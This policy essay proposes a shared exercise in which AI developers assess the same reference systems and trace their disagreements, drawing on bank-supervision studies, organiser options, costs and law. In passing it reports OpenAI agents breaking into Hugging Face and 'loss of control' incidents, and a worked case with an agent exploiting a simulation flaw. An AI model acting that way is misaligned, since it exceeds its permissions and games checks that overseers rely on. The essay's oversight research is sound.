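Engineers have traced differences between whole risk assessments before. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports on ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. According to *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, the partners then compared the results module by module to find where the uncertainty came from. One source of variation was an early step, choosing which accidents to consider. *Convergence in risk assessment for SEVESO sites*, which discusses the project, points out that analysts had no agreed definition of these accidents. Some might study the total loss of a tank's contents and others a fire in the largest tank, depending on the analyst and the country's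 approach to regulation.

AI developers choose their scenarios just as freely. If A considers a lone science graduate and B a well-funded team, they may give opposite answers but agree once they assess the same attacker. The organiser can check this by asking both to assess one agreed scenario, but it should keep their original answers. If a developer never considered the well-funded team, its procedure has a gap that the common scenario would hide.

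Differences in thresholds show up when two developers have similar scores but make different decisions. They are the simplest differences to test, because the organiser can send every developer the same scores, as in a paper case. They are disagreements about policy, unless one developer has misread its own rules.

Items 1 and 2 of the sample set can directly show a disagreement about safeguards, because they are the same model with and without a filter. Two developers that agree about item 2 but disagree about item 1 probably have different views of the filter. Commissioning one red-teaming exercise, giving every developer the result and asking for new estimates would test this. Any difference that remains comes from something else, such as how much each developer expects attackers to improve.

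Tolerance for remaining risk comes last because the organiser can isolate it only when the participants agree on every earlier step. Suppose every participant accepts that a system would lead to five extra successes per 100 attackers, but only some would release it. They may still be assuming different numbers of attackers, for example. The organiser should ask each developer what number would change its answer, and why.

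### The exchange test

Each test in the last column of the table is an exchange test. The organiser makes one step the same for everyone, has the participants redo the steps that follow, and measures how much of the disagreement disappears:

share removed = 1 − (gap afterwards / gap before).

With more than two participants, the organiser can use a measure of spread instead of the gap. The Basel Committee did this when it recalculated nine banks' VaR in one common way. The spread fell by a third on average, but the change varied widely between portfolios. The standard deviation fell from 27% of the mean to 3% for one equity portfolio, and rose from 19% to 22% for one interest rate portfolio.

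Giving both developers the same estimate for one step can increase their disagreement if two differences had been cancelling out. In item 1, A and B agreed on the remaining risk only because A thought the model helped attackers less and the filter stopped fewer of them. If the organiser tells both that 20% of attackers get past the filter, A's estimate becomes 100 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8 extra successes per 100 attackers and B's becomes 100 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 5, about six times as many. The organiser should therefore run exchange tests on some items where the verdicts agree.

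The organiser can prepare one set of results for every developer to judge, or remove the names and have each developer judge the other's results. Suppose A called a system low risk and B called it high risk. If A changes its rating to high after reading B's evidence, the disagreement came from the testing, but if A still says low, it came from how A interprets evidence. A may also reject B's evidence because it doesn't trust tests it did not run. The organiser should ask why, since A may have a sound criticism of B's tests.

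When there are many participants, an alternative is to trace disagreements statistically. The Basel Committee also used rank correlation to compare 17 banks' risk figures with their modelling choices. It called a choice a strong driver if chance alone would produce a correlation that strong at most 5% of the time. It warned that a weak correlation might only mean that few banks differed on that choice, and that a hidden third factor could produce a strong one, so it added expert judgement.

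Looking for choices that match the ranking of risk estimates would hardly work with five developers. Suppose two use automated judges, three use human judges, and the two with automated judges give the two lowest risk estimates. Five developers form ten pairs, so any particular pair would be the lowest two by chance one time in ten. The organiser would also be checking dozens of such choices, and several would match the ranking by luck. An exchange test deliberately changes one thing, so it needs only two participants.

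### An invented case, from verdict to finding

Suppose A and B both assess item 3, GLM-5.3 with hacking tools on an isolated network. They agree on the scenario and use the same simulated attack, which takes many hours. A reports that the model succeeds in 18% of attempts, below A's threshold of 50%, and answers "no". B reports 58%, above B's threshold of 40%, and answers "yes". Their scores on the harmless set-up questions match, so both are running the same model.

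The logs show that when an attempt succeeded only because the agent exploited a flaw in the simulation, A counted it as a failure and B counted it as a success. The organiser has each developer score the other's transcripts.

| | Scored by A's rule | Scored by B's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A's transcripts** | 18% | 24% |
| **B's transcripts** | 46% | 58% |

The original gap is 58 − 18 = 40 points. If both use A's rule, it falls to 28 points, and if both use B's rule, it falls to 34. The scoring rule accounts for 6 to 12 points, depending on which rule the organiser applies to both, and the transcripts account for the other 28 to 34. The organiser should report both ranges, because neither rule is a better choice of standard.

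The verdicts give a different impression. If A adopts only B's transcripts, its score is 46%, still below 50%, and its answer is still "no". Adopting only B's scoring rule or only B's threshold doesn't change A's answer either. The answer changes only if A adopts B's transcripts together with B's scoring rule or threshold. An organiser that exchanged one step at a time and looked only at A's verdict would therefore conclude that no step mattered. B's answer, however, changes to "no" when B adopts only A's transcripts, which lower its score to 24%.

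Most of the gap comes from the transcripts, so the organiser looks at how the developers produced them. A repeats the attack in B's harness, with A's own prompts and staff. Under A's scoring rule, its score rises from 18% to 43%, close to the 46% from B's transcripts. A's logs show that its harness deletes the oldest part of a long conversation, including the passwords and network addresses that the agent has found.

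One item could be a special case, so A runs the same comparison on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score rises from 15% to 36%. A's harness therefore gives lower scores than B's, but B's could be inflating them, for example by giving the agent hints. To check, the organiser uses a set of long, harmless problems and a trained model that it knows can solve 80% of them when given a password. With the password, A gets 52% in its own harness and 77% in B's.

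A's harness loses information during long tasks, which lowered A's scores by 21 to 25 points in three comparisons. This is a specific fault that A can fix. It doesn't show that A has underestimated its own models, because A may have trained them to work in this harness, much as Anthropic had optimised its tool format for Claude before testing OpenAI's models with it. To find out, A would have to repeat one of its own recent assessments in a better harness.

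The threshold difference remains after the repair, so at 43% A still answers "no" under its own policy, while B would answer "yes". This difference is not an error, and A could reasonably keep its threshold.

### What shared loans reveal about banks

An exercise with six reference systems offers few chances to compare developers. Researchers have had thousands of chances to compare banks, because several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and each must estimate the same borrower's risk. Unlike the hypothetical portfolios, these loans are real and the banks have money at stake.

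Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, used estimates that nine large US banks gave the Federal Reserve in May 2011. They kept the 659 loans that at least two banks had rated, for a total of 1,795 ratings. They then separated the effect of the loan from the effect of the bank, much as the organiser separates a system's effect from a developer's. Anything unusual about a loan affected every bank that held it, so a pattern that remained in one bank's ratings came from that bank.

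Banks' estimates of the probability of default were often far apart. The median was 0.36%, and in more than a tenth of the pairs of ratings the two banks differed by over one percentage point. But only three of the eight banks that Firestone and Rezende compared with the median bank were consistently higher or lower than it. For loss given default, seven of the eight were. The estimates ranged from 12.79 percentage points below the median bank's to 17.44 points above. On identical loans, the bank with the highest loss-given-default estimates would need about twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest.

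A bank that was low on one estimate was about equally likely to be high or low on the other (the correlation was −0.11). If AI developers are similar, an organiser cannot label a developer "lenient" based on a single step.

Firestone and Rezende do not conclude that the banks with low estimates were wrong. True losses may differ between banks because some are better at recovering money from borrowers in trouble. Safeguards are similar, since a company with good monitoring may rightly expect less misuse of a system it would run itself. The banks also held larger shares of the loans on which they expected smaller losses, which suggests that they believed their own estimates. It could also mean that they wanted loans that required little capital.

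In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) examined whether incentives help explain why banks' risk estimates differ. Using data on 15 banks and 14,870 loan facilities from 2010 to 2013, they compared each bank's default probabilities with the median for the same loan. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital, which gain most from a low estimate, reported lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default probabilities were 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a median probability of 0.7%.

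They then tested other explanations. Banks with little capital might be more relaxed about risk, but the relationship also held for the same bank over time. Those banks might choose only loans they considered safe, but the relationship was even stronger among lead banks, which have other reasons to take part. Poor skill would produce errors in both directions, not a consistent bias. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates they charged, as if the banks set prices using information missing from their reports to supervisors. The later journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), keeps the main finding.

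Newer evidence is less clear. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026) studied shared loans from late 2014 to mid-2025. The median gap between the highest and lowest default probability for a borrower was 0.51 percentage points, or about 90% of the median estimate. The researchers found no sign that banks short of capital reported systematically lower risk, although they do not rule out bias. The two studies use different data from different years, so the newer one doesn't refute the older. An incentive to underestimate risk is a plausible cause of disagreement, but an organiser shouldn't assume it.

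Jin and colleagues also separated disagreement due to the banks' models from the rest. For each bank, they estimated from its earlier loans in the same industry how much weight it gave to facts such as profit and debt, then used those weights to predict how it would rate the shared borrower. In the transport industry, the weight on profitability varied about fourfold between banks. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was only about 0.35, so the weights left much of the variation in ratings unexplained. An organiser could make a similar but rougher comparison by checking whether a developer's answers match what one would predict from its published system cards. A mismatch might mean that the developer treats the exercise differently from its ordinary work.

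Reference systems are poorly suited to detecting a commercial motive, because no participant profits from giving another company's model a low risk rating. The organiser could instead compare a developer's ratings of its own model with other developers' ratings of it. Suppose A's risk estimates for other companies' models are usually 0.2 below the median on the base-10 logarithmic scale, but its estimate for its own model is 0.9 below. The extra 0.7 means that A's estimate for its own model is about a fifth of what its usual ratings would predict. Bias would explain this, but so would A's greater knowledge of its own model. The organiser would need to compare ratings of many models to learn much about either explanation.

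### What each pattern supports

| Pattern | What it supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's estimates are lower by a similar amount on every system | Its procedure has a lower level, which readers can allow for on similar systems | That the others are right |
| A developer differs on one system only | Something about that system or that round of testing affected it | Anything about its procedure in general, until a second team repeats the assessment |
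| The gap closes when both use one harness | The harness caused the gap | That the developer's own models are affected |
| Developers reach different calls from one set of scores | Their thresholds, or their readings of them, differ | Which threshold is better |
| Developers agree without a filter and differ with one | They trust the filter to different degrees | Who is right, unless somebody measures how well it works |
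| The verdicts match but the steps do not | Differences cancel out on this system | That the developers would agree about another one |

Whether an assessment agrees with the others does not show whether it is right. The amount of disagreement is also a poor measure of danger, since Jin and colleagues found that greater disagreement between banks did not predict more defaults.

### Using a finding

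A developer with a faulty harness can repair it, repeat its most recent assessments and correct any published verdict that changes. If the difference was deliberate, as with a threshold, the developer can publish its reason. A developer that knows its elicitation usually recovers only part of a model's ability can add a safety margin until the elicitation improves.

To improve the next round, the organiser should rewrite any line that several participants misread, and it can choose a harder item to replace one on which none of them differed. Even after a round has ended, it should not publish each developer's distance from the median. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons could lead banks to report what they think other banks believe. Reporting the cause of a difference instead gives developers less to copy. The organiser should also run its exchange tests before participants discuss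 their answers. Jin and colleagues found that lenders' estimates moved closer together after they renegotiated a loan, and an organiser could not easily tell whether such a change came from learning or from conformity.

The public can use a finding like this to interpret developers' other reports. Someone who knows about A's harness would give little weight to a "no" from A about long cyberattacks until A has repeated the test, but would have no reason to doubt A's results on short tasks or on biology. Someone who knows that A's threshold is 50% and B's is 40% could see that the two companies would give different answers about a model scoring 45%. A ranking of developers from strict to lenient would be much less useful, because a developer can be strict at one step and lenient at the next.

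## Who could run the exercise, and what stands in the way

The organiser of a shared exercise has to collect developers' confidential methods, find out why their answers differ and publish conclusions that some developers may dislike. In EU banking, the law gives this job to the EBA and the national supervisors. No organisation has this job for AI, and each candidate lacks something the job requires.

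### Possible organisers

| Organiser | Authority over developers | Skill | Access to secrets | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | None | Strong on cyber and chemistry, but few resources | Has tested models before release | Doubtful, because of its ties to the White House |
| UK AISI | None | Strong, with experience of joint tests | Has tested models before release | Government body that does not regulate developers |
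| International network of institutes | None | Varies by member | Several governments would see the submissions | No single government controls it |
| EU AI Office | Legal powers | Growing; took part in one joint test | Can demand information | Independent of industry, but enforces rules against the participants |
| Frontier Model Forum | Only what members agree to | Can draw on members' staff | Members already share some information | Weak, since the members are developers |
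| Independent auditor | Only by contract | Varies by organisation | Varies by contract | Depends on funding and publication rights |

The US centre CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), worked with Scale AI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the developers withheld the test data because models overfit to widely distributed tests. An organiser would have to protect its hidden-ability problems in the same way.

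CAISI is a less convincing candidate because it has limited resources and may not be independent. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It also has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings. The White House has already kept related work private. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

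UK AISI has more money and has already led half of a joint test. But it depends on developers' consent, and American companies may hesitate to show a foreign government how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The international network would spread control of the exercise among several governments, but its members would have to agree on who may read the submissions.

The EU AI Office could demand much of the information that other possible organisers would have to request, but that power makes it poorly suited to running a voluntary round. Participants would have good reason to submit guarded answers, because a developer whose harness turned out to be faulty would have given the evidence to its own regulator.

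If the Frontier Model Forum ran the exercise, its members might share more with it than with a government, but outsiders would have little reason to trust a reassuring report from it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that few details of their information-sharing arrangement are public.

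There is no established scheme for accrediting auditors of AI risk assessments. The nearest thing is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside a developer. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

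OpenAI's terms are narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

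Embedded evaluators examine one company's own models at a time, so their reports cannot replace a shared exercise. METR comes closest to a common auditor because it works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its two reports could differ because it had different access at each company. But embedded evaluators can see things that a shared model would never reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls and norms around a model as on the model itself, such as whether a company's monitors cover every use of it.

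UK AISI is probably the best organiser for a voluntary first round, since it has the skill and budget and does not regulate the participants. It could reduce the risk of political interference by committing to a publication date beforehand and letting a panel with no ties to any participant decide what the report contains.

### What a round would cost

Published figures cover only parts of the cost, so the estimates below combine them with the assumptions that an hour of specialist time costs $200 and that a full assessment takes 1,200 hours, as in the invented example of developer B. A team of six, the size of METR's group at Anthropic, would work those hours in five weeks. OpenAI's pilots are on a similar or larger scale, with six weeks for Transluce's (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*) and four months for Apollo's.

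Running a very large open-weight model is expensive mainly because of its size. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes of weights alone fill

5,600 / 141 ≈ 40 chips.

The model also needs memory for its conversations, and servers usually hold eight chips, so six servers (48 chips) are a realistic minimum. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $104,000 a month. Participants could share them, although running many tests at once would take more servers.

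A trial with human volunteers costs more because it has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each of the two groups needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

volunteers. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 40% with it, this gives 29 people per group. For a rise from 10% to 25% it gives 97, and for a rise from 10% to 14%, developer A's estimate in the invented form, it gives 1,031. A trial with 30 people per group that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model gives no help.

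| Part | Basis of the estimate | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paper case in several versions | 120 staff hours | $24,000 per participant |
| Recovering a hidden ability in a small model | 300 staff hours | $60,000 per participant |
| Simulated network attacks on an open-weight model | 100 runs at UK AISI's $46 each | $4,600 per participant |
| Hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro | 48 chips for a month | $104,000, shared |
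| Full assessment without a human trial | 1,200 staff hours | $240,000 per participant |
| Human trial | 194 volunteers at an assumed $3,000 each for pay, materials and supervision | $582,000 per trial |

If five developers each ran such a trial, they would spend about $2.9 million in total. One shared trial would save most of this, but it wouldn't show how the developers' own trials differ. A shared trial suits a round that studies how developers interpret evidence, and the organiser could reuse its results as a paper case.

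The organiser should also budget for people to read transcripts. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI. They spent six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or lacked key details, according to Mother Jones.

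### Reasons to answer differently from usual

Every participant would know which system is the reference and could assign its best staff to it. The exercise would then measure the best a developer can do, while its ordinary assessments might be much hastier. Embedded evaluators could check for this difference. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or refute specific safety claims by a developer and report publicly. One such claim could be that staff assessed the reference system the same way they assessed the company's latest release. METR could probably test this at Anthropic. At OpenAI, METR's two assessments cover alignment and monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the check might need a new agreement.

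A developer may also gain from its verdict on a rival's model. Companies that sell access to closed models benefit if governments and customers consider free open-weight models dangerous, while a company that releases its own weights benefits if they don't. Every participant competes with Moonshot, so excluding Moonshot from judging its own model doesn't remove this motive.

The organiser could look for this bias with a paper case, which is a file of the reference model's test results, changed slightly so that staff can't recognise the model, with the maker's name left out. If a developer called the named model dangerous and the anonymous one safe, the name could be the reason. But the developer may also have learned something from running the named model, so the organiser should ask about this before drawing a conclusion.

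### Policies that refer to competitors' models

Overrating a rival's model can also help a developer relax its own rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks measured risk partly against competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company with such a policy might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

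The companies reason that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. Under OpenAI's conditions, it had to rigorously confirm the competitor's situation, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Williams and colleagues accept that measuring added risk is usually sensible, but doubt that companies can reliably measure it relative to a competitor's model. A company could overestimate the other model's abilities, or underestimate safeguards that it can't see. Even accurate measurements would not be enough, because the argument about misuse assumes that attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from combining the two models.

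An invented example shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose 100 people want to build a weapon. Forty know of an open-weight model with no filter, and sixty know only company B's chat service. Both models raise the success rate by 25 percentage points, and 8% of attackers get past B's filter. The expected number of extra successes is

40 × 0.25 + 60 × 0.08 × 0.25 = 10 + 1.2 = 11.2.

If B removes its filter because the open model is just as capable, the number rises to 100 × 0.25 = 25. If all 100 attackers had known of the open model and switched to it, the number would have been 25 with or without B's filter.

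The argument is weaker for harms that don't require an attacker. Bad health advice from a chatbot reaches more people when a second company relaxes its rules. Williams and colleagues note that two models, each with a 1% chance of loss of control, could double the risk. Small increases can also compound. If five companies in turn each accept a 5% increase in total risk, the total rises by about 28% (1.05⁵ − 1).

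The brief gives no example of a company lowering its safeguards under one of these policies. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and its board must now approve any case that relies heavily on this reasoning.

A shared exercise could make such mistakes rarer, because several developers would have tested the same competing model and compared results. It could also give a company the confirmation it needs to lower its safeguards. That risk is small when the reference system is an open-weight model, since any company can test one at any time. Each developer could reduce the risk further by stating publicly before the round that it will not use the results to justify weaker safeguards. Developers should do this independently, because an agreement among rivals about their products could raise competition law problems.

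### Competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal without weighing their benefits. They judge most other agreements by whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm, a test called the "rule of reason".

Felstead applies these rules to four versions of a scheme in which developers pause work when a model shows dangerous abilities. A company that pauses independently faces little risk under competition law. Companies that sign a contract to pause together face considerable risk because the contract limits their output. An independent auditor that tells every company when to pause may create a similar problem, although an objective test would strengthen the argument for applying the rule of reason. Pausing because a law requires it does not break competition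 law.

By this reasoning, an exercise that only compares risk assessments should be fairly safe legally, as long as no release depends on the outcome. It would become riskier if participants agreed on a common threshold and promised to hold back any model above it. Participants should also send their answers only to the organiser, which should refuse information about prices, customers or launch dates. Two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, were willing to test each other's models under existing law in 2025, although each used only the other's public models.

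The remaining uncertainty can deter lawyers. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors, but withdrew them in 2024. Anthropic has asked regulators for new guidance. Felstead recommends that the government consider such guidance, or legislation based on existing rules for information sharing and joint research. A faster remedy is the Justice Department's business review procedure, in which companies describe a plan and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable answer would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who can also sue.

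### Trade secrets, lawsuits and dangerous results

The logs needed to explain a disagreement also contain a company's prompts, tools and elicitation techniques. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows one way to protect them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The excluded material includes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. A shared exercise would also need a category for techniques that would help a rival build a better model.

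Participants may also worry about creating evidence for a lawsuit. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A plaintiff could use a document showing that a company had learned its tests underestimate dangerous abilities. Williams and colleagues point out that a company also faces a related danger if it recognises a risk, adds safeguards and later weakens them, because it can no longer claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

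One remedy is to give companies time to fix faults before the results are published. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a period. The organiser could set a fixed limit, such as 90 days, and then publish whether or not the company had finished. A stronger remedy would be a law that prevents a participant's submission from being used in civil lawsuits. This would encourage candid answers, but it could also protect a company that learned about a fault and ignored it. Lawmakers could limit the protection to faults that the company corrects before the deadline.

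Results about a public model can help people who want to misuse it. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 attackers did not know that the open-weight model could help them, and they would learn this from a report that included the model's scores on biological weapons tasks. Delaying the report until the maker fixes the problem doesn't work for open weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The public report should therefore describe the causes of disagreement, such as a harness that deletes old messages, but omit the model's scores on dangerous tasks and the prompts that raised them. Government institutes with secure facilities could receive the full results.

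### What banks must do and AI developers need not

Article 78 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive makes the banks' exercises compulsory. If a bank's results differ significantly from its peers', its supervisor has to investigate. The supervisor must take corrective action if the bank's approach clearly underestimates its capital needs for reasons other than real differences in risk. The correction must not push banks towards a standard method or encourage them to copy one another.

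The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some comparable powers over individual models. The Commission can request information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the information is insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate their own. A shared exercise would require one provider to assess another's model, and the Commission has no express power to order that. The Code of Practice adds commitments about signatories' own models and lets each signatory choose its own safe reference model.

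US states mostly require disclosure. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes the reports that developers must write about their own internal use of models under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. It proposes one standard format that satisfies all three, which would make the reports easier to compare, but the underlying procedures would differ as much as before. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks. SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify developers' models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

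In September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and does not set a common auditor or a single testing method. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's principle that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Under the accord, the companies will also meet regularly to set standards, and it suggests that laws could later make its steps compulsory.

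| Instrument | Binding? | Whose system does a company have to assess? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Requirements Directive, Article 78 | Yes | Benchmark portfolios shared by all banks |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Its own |
| EU Code of Practice | For companies that sign | Its own |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Yes | Its own |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills | None; outside bodies would check developers' systems |
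| White House accord | No | Its own |

None of the AI instruments in the table requires a developer to take part in a shared exercise, so a first round has to be voluntary. A legislator who wanted to change this could copy Article 78 fairly closely, including its limits on correction. The legislator would also have to decide who pays and name a body that can investigate, which in the United States would mean giving an institute such as CAISSI new powers and a much larger budget.

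### A minimal first round

A first round could avoid most of these obstacles by leaving out rivals' models. It would use the paper case about biological weapons, expanded from two versions to four, and a small open-weight model in which the organiser has hidden an ability to solve harmless science problems.

| Feature | Choice | Problem it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The accord's signatories except Nvidia: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | No law compels participation, but these companies have already promised to meet about standards |
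| Organiser | UK AISI, with an outside panel that controls the report | Conflict between helping developers and policing them |
| Paper case | An imaginary model in four versions, in which 15%, 25%, 40% or 60% of novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task, against 10% without the model | Rivalry, dangerous knowledge and the cost of testing |
| Hidden ability | Harmless problems, with the model's full score known only to the organiser | Agreement on a wrong answer |
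| Release decisions | Each company decides alone what to do with the findings | Competition law |
| Secrets | Redactions only in categories set beforehand | Late vetoes |
| Publication | All answers to the paper case, and causes of disagreement, after 90 days | Long delays, with time for repairs |

The organiser should send the four versions one at a time in a random order and collect each answer before sending the next. A committee that saw all four at once could pick a neat dividing line that it would not use in an ordinary assessment.

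At the assumed rates, each participating developer would spend about 420 hours, or $84,000. Three staff organising the exercise for six months would add about 2,900 hours, or $576,000. The total for five developers would be about $1 million, plus a small amount for computing. This is a tenth of CAISSI's annual budget and less than the cost of two human trials.

The organiser should publish the individual answers to the paper case, naming the companies that agree. These answers reveal nothing about a product because the model is imaginary. The hidden-ability test results could embarrass a company, so the organiser could publish them without names and confirm after 90 days whether each participant has fixed the faults it found.

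The organiser could use the answers to decide what to add in a second round. If the developers changed their verdicts at different versions of the paper case, the organiser could ask them to explain their thresholds before it spent money on real systems. If they agreed on the paper case but recovered very different shares of the hidden ability, the organiser should add Kimi K3.1 Pro with full logs next, because elicitation would more likely be the problem. If a company refused to let the organiser publish the cause of its result, the organiser should report the refusal and reconsider whether voluntary participation is enough.
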